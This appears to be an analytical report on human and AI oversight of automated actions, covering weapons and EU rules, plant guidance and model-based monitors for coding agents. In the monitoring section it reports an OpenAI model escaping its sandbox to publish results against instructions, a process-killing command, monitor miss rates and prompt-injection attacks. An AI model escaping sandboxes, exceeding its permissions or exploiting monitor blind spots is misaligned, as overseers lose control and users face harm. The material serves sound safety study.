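A US Defense Department policy in effect since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For weapons, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. A minimum window gives the person time to respond, but doesn't ensure that they have any information to base the decision on.

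The choice between approval and veto depends on whether a missing command is worse than a wrong one. Suppose the waterworks agent proposes 200 dose changes a week, two of them wrong, and the operator is away from the screen a tenth of the time but otherwise catches every error, which is a generous assumption. If the operator must approve each change, no wrong change takes effect, but about 20 changes a week have to wait, and one of them may be an increase that a storm requires within two minutes. If the operator can only veto changes, none waits longer than the veto window, but a wrong one takes effect about once every five weeks. The designers could combine the two by requiring approval to lower the dose and allowing only a veto when the agent raises it within a safe range.

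In each arrangement, the person needs information, time, skill, a working control and the freedom to refuse.

| Need | Approval | Veto | Stop control | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed action, the reasons for it, and some evidence that does not come from the agent | The same, plus the time left | Live readings and the agent's current goal | The state of the process and the agent's latest actions |
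| Time | Enough to check every request | Enough to notice the request and check it | A gap between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Enough to understand the situation before acting |
| Skill | Judging whether an action is right | Judging it quickly | Recognising abnormal behaviour | Running the process by hand |
| Working control | A gate the agent cannot bypass | A veto that also cancels copies of the command waiting in a queue | A stop that leaves the process safe | Manual controls that work without the agent |
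| Freedom to refuse | No penalty for causing delays | No penalty for vetoing an action that turns out to be sound | No penalty for halting production | A fallback if the person is not ready to take over |

Takeover on request also depends on the controller detecting when it has reached its limits. A controller with a fouled chlorine sensor will not request a takeover, because all its readings look normal.

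### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe these arrangements using a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 1978 in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. A paper that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 contains the best-known version:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
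| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

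The strong form of the view limits a loop to level 4 or below. Approval is level 5 and a veto is level 6. Supervision with a stop control is closest to level 7, although the scale covers only whether the person finds out what the system did, not whether they can interrupt it. Takeover on request doesn't fit a single level, because the system moves from a high level to a low one partway through.

A single number also doesn't show which parts of the loop the computer performs. An agent that only recommends a dose is at level 4, but if it also chooses which readings the operator sees, the operator may have no basis for disagreeing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Even with this change, the scale leaves out how serious the action is, how many other systems the same person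 is watching and how much time the person has. One level 6 system might allow an hour for a veto and another only five seconds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written the moderate form into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include some that organisations use in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. It places most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops the system, and some measures may fall to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs:

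1. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and particularly those that remain after other safeguards.
3. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.
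4. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge to do five things: (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it; (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output; (c) interpret the output correctly; (d) disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system; and (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.
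5. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

Only paragraph 5 requires approval before an action. In other cases, a provider could comply by letting a person supervise the system and stop it. Paragraph 4 covers information, part of the necessary skill and a working control, but sets no minimum time for a decision. A supervisor's freedom to refuse depends partly on Article 26, which requires deployers to give supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly protects a supervisor whose employer resents the cost of a shutdown.

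*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on people to reduce risks without evidence that they can. Paragraph 4(b) shows that legislators knew about automation bias, but a supervisor who is fully aware of it can still have no independent reading to check the output against.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay was meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be put in place first. The December 2027 date would probably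 apply to the waterworks agent if it counted as a safety component of the water supply.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can interrupt.

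The directive sets several limits on these weapons:

- A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
- Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
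- Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only objects such as missiles as targets, and if they defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle individually. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it sets no limits on a software agent that attacks computer networks.

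In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's 2023 text requires less than that. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, without anyone approving each shot. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that could operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. These weapons can already choose targets but are not authorised to do so.

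On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or make commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

Bills in Congress would make the requirements more specific. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that one would define human judgement as supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. A House committee's version would extend the directive to AI that helps to plan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls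 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would address a gap in the operator-based categories, because an officer who picks targets from a list compiled by an AI system formally makes the selection but may never see the targets the system left out.

### AI in plants and utilities

Nine government agencies from seven countries have applied this view to operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. In December 2025 they published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), for organisations that run services such as power and water.

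The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their table of risks explains that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They see a role for smaller predictive models close to the equipment, for tasks such as detecting anomalies. They place language models typically in the business network, where the models may analyse data exported from the plant.

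CISA and ASD's ACSC are less strict about AI that controls equipment directly. In section 2.4, they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for equipment with tight timing requirements. In section 4.1, they add that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the plant to determine when a person must intervene. When an AI system only makes recommendations, they suggest passing these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

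Sections 2.4 and 4.1 also recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system, instead of giving the AI system lasting access to the plant. At the waterworks, this could work as follows:

1. The plant sends its flow, cloudiness and chlorine readings through a one-way link to an outside network.
2. The AI system analyses them there and recommends a dose.
3. An operator compares the recommendation with an instrument inside the plant.
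4. If the operator agrees, they enter the new dose in the plant's own control system, which applies its usual limits.

The AI system has no connection to the actuator, so an intruder who takes it over can falsify its recommendations but cannot use it to run the pump directly. This separation physically enforces the strong form. But if the operator enters every recommendation without checking it, the AI system in effect controls the pump again, though with a delay.

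To check recommendations, operators need to know how often the system is wrong. The agencies advise them to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps, of which 10 are about to fail. It detects 9 of those but also raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the healthy pumps, or about 50. Only 9 of the about 59 alarms are real, so an alarm is a good reason to inspect a pump but not to replace it. The agencies also want operators to log the AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can later tell who or what made a decision.

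The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. In Section 4.2, they ask operators to plan for attacks on the AI system and to update their safety procedures to cover the new ways it can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Manual control works as a fallback only if somebody can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that relying on AI erodes this skill. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature readings or their own senses.

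CISA and ASD's ACSC list improved safety and reliability among the benefits of human involvement but give no measurements. Their advice is most convincing on data flow, because the protection there comes from how the systems are connected and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

Critics object that a person who is formally in charge may have no real control but still take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches the social effects of technology, called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

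Suppose one operator supervises the waterworks agent at ten sites, and the agent makes 20 changes an hour at each. The operator then has 200 changes to check every hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. If people fall ill, the log will show that the operator was on duty and had a stop button, but it may not show that checking a change properly takes two minutes, so the job would have needed nearly seven people.

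The same concern has arisen in the debate over weapons. In Small Wars Journal (2026), the military ethicist Jovana Davidovic argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens, and that developers are responsible for what their systems do. Tsotniashvili, whom the journal also quotes, wants more specific rules to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial" and warns that a law without accountability mechanisms may preserve only the appearance of human control.

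Supporters of keeping the final decision with a person can reply that this objection applies to nominal supervision, and that responsibility should rest with whoever has control. If the operator lacked the information, time, skill, working control or freedom to refuse that the job required, whoever designed the job is responsible. The company also shouldn't count that operator as a safeguard in its hazard analysis. It can instead slow the agent down, hire more operators, leave the loop open, or rely on an automatic trip and say so.

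The strong form avoids part of the problem because a person who enters each command has at least chosen to act, but that person can still be misled. If an AI system had supplied all of Ramos's information in 2009, he would have given the order himself and had even less chance of discovering the error.

The reply sets a fair standard, but companies have little reason to meet it because naming a supervisor is cheaper than redesigning a system. A law could change this by requiring a company that blames its operator to prove that the operator had the means to prevent the harm.

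## The case for using AI models to supervise automated actions

The waterworks operator could not properly check 200 changes an hour, and hiring more people helps only until the agents speed up again. Some AI developers therefore want a second AI model to check the actions and pass only the doubtful ones to a person.

Proponents also argue that fixed rules are not enough on their own because, like the building manager's policy, they do not capture the user's purpose. A language model can read the user's request, so it may be able to tell a folder the user wanted deleted from one that was merely in the agent's way.

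The best-documented examples are models that supervise coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both used to rely on people to approve commands that the rules did not already allow. Both now offer a mode in which a model handles most approvals.

### From a proposed action to a decision

In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, an action goes through these steps, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

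1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes files.
2. Fixed rules immediately allow some actions, including reading files and editing files in the user's project. The rest go to a supervising model, the classifier.
3. The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the proposed one.
4. It gives a quick verdict without reasoning, and leans towards blocking.
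5. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it gives a final verdict.
6. The program that carries out the agent's commands runs the action or withholds it. If it withholds the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

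The classifier only returns a verdict. The program in step 6 enforces it, much as the gateway did for the heating agent.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because they could lead it to approve an action it would otherwise block. It also hides the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, to guard against prompt injection. But this means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or guessed it.

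Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks. A second agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this process with figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The first agent found another way in four of the seven denied cases, so people had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

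### Monitoring a whole sequence

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over a sequence, as with the agent that deleted both copies of its files. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub.

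OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

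OpenAI published no error rates for this test, and its severity ratings are open to question. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

In August 2026 OpenAI described stricter monitoring for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. The monitors read the models' actions and, where available, their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time, so the monitoring can cut a harmful sequence short but may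 not prevent its first steps. SecurityWeek reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

### Published error rates

Most published error rates come from the developers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used tasks that deliberately left an action's target, scope or risk unclear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures, some from a pilot in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system to find weaknesses.

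| System | Who measured it | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues | Harmful actions among 253 on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Anthropic | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions | 11% |
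| Auto mode, strengthened | Apollo Research with Anthropic | Synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

False alarm rates also vary. In a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' work, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Auto-review denied 0.9 percent of requests that OpenAI's users had approved, though some of those denials may have been correct. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, auto mode's classifier blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless actions it reviewed.

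These figures depend heavily on the test. Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different kind of work and does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. More than a third of the actions in their test never reached the classifier because fixed rules had already allowed them, but the classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the harmful actions it did review. Anthropic's 17 percent comes from real work but only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

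A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how hard it is to separate the supervisor's contribution from the agent's. The testers made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against the newest Claude models without it, so there was almost nothing for the supervisor to block. The supervisor's effect was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with no restrictions and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

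### What an alarm means when harm is rare

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and a monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The monitor catches 9 harmful actions, misses one and raises about 100 false alarms (0.01 × 9,990). As with the model that predicted pump failures, most alarms are false. Only 9 of the 109 are real, or about one in 12. If the agent improves and only one of its 10,000 actions is harmful, the monitor still raises about 100 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 112 is real. Each alarm is therefore less likely to be real when the agent is safer, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

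The monitor still saves a great deal of work. If each check takes two minutes, a person needs about three and a half hours to check 109 alarms, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 actions. However, that person may no longer take the alarms seriously by the hundredth one.

The same arithmetic explains why auto mode's classifier gives two verdicts. In Anthropic's tests, the quick verdict alone missed 6.6 percent of real harmful actions and wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch 9.3 of the 10 harmful actions among the 10,000 above and raise 849 false alarms. Adding the second verdict reduces the false alarms to 40 and the catches to 8.3, so about one block in six is justified. Most wrong blocks do little harm, because the agent just tries something else.

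### Actions that cannot be undone

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose each harmful action deletes a file, and dealing with a false alarm takes five minutes. A designer could make the monitor stricter, so that it misses only 5 percent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. This adds about 900 false alarms, or 75 hours of work, and prevents half a deletion on average. If someone can restore the file from a backup in an hour, the stricter setting adds 75 hours of work to save half an hour. If there is no backup and the file took 1,000 hours to produce, the same 75 hours of work saves 500 hours on average.

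When a single miss would be a disaster, the average number of misses also matters less than the chance of having any. If each harmful action has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

To bring this down to 1 percent, the monitor could miss only about one harmful action in 1,000, and every miss rate in the table is higher. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

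Letting an agent act first and correct itself afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that shows a coding agent what each command has changed and lets it undo the changes. Of 682 tasks, 21.2 percent ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent when nothing checked the agent. The difference could be chance, but being able to undo changes didn't reduce the harm. One reason is that an agent cannot take back a password it has sent to someone.

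### When the agent and its supervisor make the same mistake

Critics object that an AI supervisor may fail on the same actions as the agent, because the two models learned from similar data, share a developer or read the same misleading text. The layers of protection are then not independent, as when the waterworks' alarm and trip used the same sensor.

Tests with planted commands can understate how often a monitor misses an agent's own harmful actions, because the monitor may share the misunderstandings that cause them. Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of planted harmful actions, but half of the agent's own harmful actions come from shared misunderstandings, and the monitor misses 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Its real miss rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 percent, five times the rate measured in the test.

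Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses suggests that this happens. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite a project's history. The agent had presumably read the request the same way.

Studies of language models in general also support the objection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more alike among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying design.

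One reply is to use a supervisor from a different company. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by asking models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

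n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

By this measure, the three models provide little more evidence than one. Among the leading models, those from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company, contrary to the earlier finding about developers. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small, freely available ones (0.07). But a panel mixing the two kinds was right 91.5 percent of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than the three leading models together (93.3 percent). Judging answers differs from judging an agent's actions, so the correlation between the errors of agents and their supervisors could be higher or lower.

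Giving the supervisor different information from the agent looks more promising. Wu and colleagues point out that a standard command to clear out old files and rebuild a program may delete only temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in each project. An approver that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and shows the approver what the command did. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the previous state.

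The Caper tests used 102 tasks with a hidden danger, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. When the approver saw only the conversation and the command, it let harm through in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless ones. When the same model also saw the command's effects, these figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 percent. A weaker approver also blocked far fewer harmless tasks when it saw the effects, but it let slightly more harm through, so seeing the effects does not make up for a model's poor judgement.

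On the broader set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier. Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it cannot safely try out a bank transfer or a dose of chlorine.

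Developers also keep firm rules in place when a model supervises. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that the reviewer replaces only the person who approves requests, and that the sandbox's limits on files and networks still apply. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Some rules that sound firm still depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending private data outside the user's organisation, even if the user asks, but the classifier can only apply this rule if it recognises that an action would send such data. A sandbox with no network connection blocks the transfer whether or not a model recognises it.

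## Can the right limits be written before the system runs?

A sandbox without a network connection works because somebody decided beforehand that the agent shouldn't have one. Barrier functions, permission lists and automatic trips also depend on such decisions, so anyone who relies on them assumes that designers can state the important limits correctly in advance. Supporters of human decision-making and AI supervision doubt that anyone can state them all, so they want a person or a model in the loop to recognise bad actions that no rule covers. Hazard analysts think designers can find most of the limits, but only by studying the whole system.

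A written limit can fail by allowing something harmful or by blocking something necessary. The limits on one flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX allowed a series of commands that led to two crashes. In a 2026 experiment, a language model helped run a simulated chemical plant, and its safety limits sometimes blocked the correct command.

### What MCAS was for

An airliner has a small wing at its tail called the horizontal stabiliser. Tilting the stabiliser, which pilots call trimming, pushes the nose up or down for as long as it stays tilted. For quicker changes, pilots pull or push the control column, which moves the elevator, a set of hinged panels behind the stabiliser. The elevator can counteract a badly trimmed stabiliser, but only within limits.

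The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in tight turns and near a stall. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

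Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. That version acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight near a stall. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the maximum tilt to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without a high g-force, so Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, leaving only the one for angle of attack.

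### How one sensor could trigger repeated commands

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018, the sensor was a replacement that somebody had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The aircraft's computers could detect a broken circuit in a sensor but not a wrong angle from an electrically sound one, so they marked the miscalibrated sensor's readings as valid.

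With the reading stuck too high, this could happen:

1. MCAS tilts the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed it can continue for just over nine seconds, until it has added 2.5 degrees.
2. The pilot presses a switch on the control wheel to trim the nose back up.
3. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS resets.
4. Five seconds later the reading is still high, so MCAS gives another command.

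Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If the first command added 2.5 degrees and the pilot removed only half a degree, a second full command would bring the total to 4.5 degrees. The reset rule was presumably reasonable for a pilot who had finished trimming and then began a new manoeuvre, but it didn't allow for a sensor that kept reporting the old manoeuvre.

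Boeing had limited the range and rate of each command, but not the number of repetitions or their cumulative effect. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another sensor failure, killing 157. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash concluded that the use of a single sensor had met the certification requirements, but based on mistaken assumptions about pilots, including that they would respond within about four seconds.

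### Three corrections

The FAA lists seven safety issues. Three of them concern the limits on MCAS itself.

| Issue | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repeated commands after reset | Releasing the trim switch allowed a new command after five seconds | MCAS can act once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and not again until it has fallen |
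| Trim authority | Each command added to the last, wherever the stabiliser was | MCAS switches off before the stabiliser moves too far for the elevator to control the aircraft |

Boeing chose 5.5 degrees based on the sensors' tolerances and how much the airflow normally differs between the two sides of the aircraft. When the readings differ by less than that, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and the value it last used. If it last used 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 8, it uses 3 again, so one sensor that swings up and down has little effect.

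In the new design, MCAS continues on one sensor if the computers detect an electrical failure in the other. A second failure on the same flight could still trigger MCAS wrongly, but the FAA considers this extremely improbable, and the other two corrections would limit the damage to what a single command could do.

### Five readings of the accidents

An engineer who favours proven boundaries might say that Boeing limited the wrong quantity. The original limit applied to each command, whereas a safe set consists of states of the whole aircraft. The third correction is closer to such a boundary. It compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first acted, so it works regardless of why the commands occurred. But someone would still have had to recognise the need to protect the elevator's remaining control before a proof could cover it.

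After two crashes, it is easy for a hazard analyst to describe "MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal" as an unsafe control action and look for its causes in the sensor. Boeing had already assessed flight-control failures, and pilots' responses to them, before the original certification. The review after the accidents is better evidence that a wider analysis can find missing limits before they cause an accident. It uncovered problems that had not caused either crash, including a very unlikely computer fault that would have required quick action from the pilots, and wiring that ran too close together. However, few systems receive the more than 60,000 hours that the FAA spent on this one.

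MCAS's ability to start again after every touch of the trim switch violated least privilege, because it needed to move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees each time the angle of attack became high. Designers could not remove its authority altogether, because the 737 MAX would not have met the handling rules without MCAS or something similar.

The pilots already had the final decision, in the sense that they could override MCAS with the trim switches or cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault, cut off the motor and landed safely. But a pilot who corrected MCAS with only the trim switches also reset it, which allowed it to activate again.

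The MCAS redesign includes a form of supervision by a second controller, though no AI model supervised MCAS. Each of the two flight control computers now checks the other's trim commands and can block them if they differ from its own calculation for a total of one second. The standby computer uses the same sensor data as the active one, so it can detect a faulty calculation but not a faulty sensor. An AI supervisor that received only the faulty reading would have had the same difficulty, whereas comparing the two sensors requires only subtraction and no judgement.

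The MCAS case is weak evidence that the right limits cannot be written in advance. Boeing knew that the aircraft had a second sensor, how far the elevator could compensate and when MCAS would reset. It had written software to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, although the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. The accidents show that a capable company, working under a regulator, can overlook limits it has the knowledge to write, especially when it enlarges a controller's authority late in development. People study MCAS closely because it failed, so the case cannot show how often companies overlook such limits.

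### A language model running a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, reports a July 2026 experiment for which he wrote down the limits, and most of his expectations about them, before the main tests. The experiment used a simulated distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The lighter liquid leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. The specification called for a top product that was 99 percent lighter liquid and a bottom product that was 1 percent lighter liquid. Controlling both is difficult because any change that improves one also affects the other.

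Rosenthal compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Who sets the purity targets | What adjusts the flows |
|---|---|---|
| Simple control | Fixed at the specification | Conventional controllers that react to the current error |
| Predictive control | Fixed at the specification | A controller that plans ahead using a simplified model of the column |
| Language model | The model, every five minutes | The same predictive controller |
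| Language model with gate | The model, if the gate accepts its proposal | The same predictive controller |

The language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in most of the tests, received the current purities, flows and accumulated error, and returned two targets and a reason. Simple rules rejected impossible answers, such as a top target below the bottom one.

In the fourth configuration, each proposal then went to the gate, which copied the column's current state and simulated the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets. It checked the result against nine constraints, which covered the purity of both products, the amounts of liquid held at the top and bottom, whether the compositions and flows were physically possible, and the range of the actuators. If the simulation broke any constraint, the gate blocked the proposal, used the last target it had accepted, and recorded which constraint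 was broken and by how much.

### Where the model helped and where it did harm

Rosenthal scored each run by adding up its deviation from the specification over time. For example, a purity that was 0.01 off for 30 minutes added 0.3 to the score. The main comparisons cover 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition and use each configuration's 95th-percentile error, the level that only its worst 5 percent of runs exceeded.

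When the column started far from the specification and had to reach it, the language model without the gate had about 0.35 times the error of predictive control, with an upper confidence limit of 0.36. Rosenthal says this is because the predictive controller's simplified model is inaccurate that far from the specification, while the language model can choose better targets on the way. The ratio may overstate the language model's advantage, because about 416 of its 800 runs on this task failed. Rosenthal also didn't test more advanced predictive controllers, which might have reduced the difference.

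When the column was already at the specification and only had to recover from a disturbance, the language model, DeepSeek, had about 10 times the error of predictive control, with an upper confidence limit of 16 times. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, had about 1.7 to 2 times the error of predictive control. It finished only 33 of its 800 runs on the other task, too few to confirm DeepSeek's success there.

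The worst failures occurred when the language model treated a disturbed purity as its new target and followed it further and further from the specification. This happened in six of ten runs in which the feed rate suddenly rose by 20 percent. The gate reduced the worst error in this situation from 11.46 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for predictive control across the 16 combinations.

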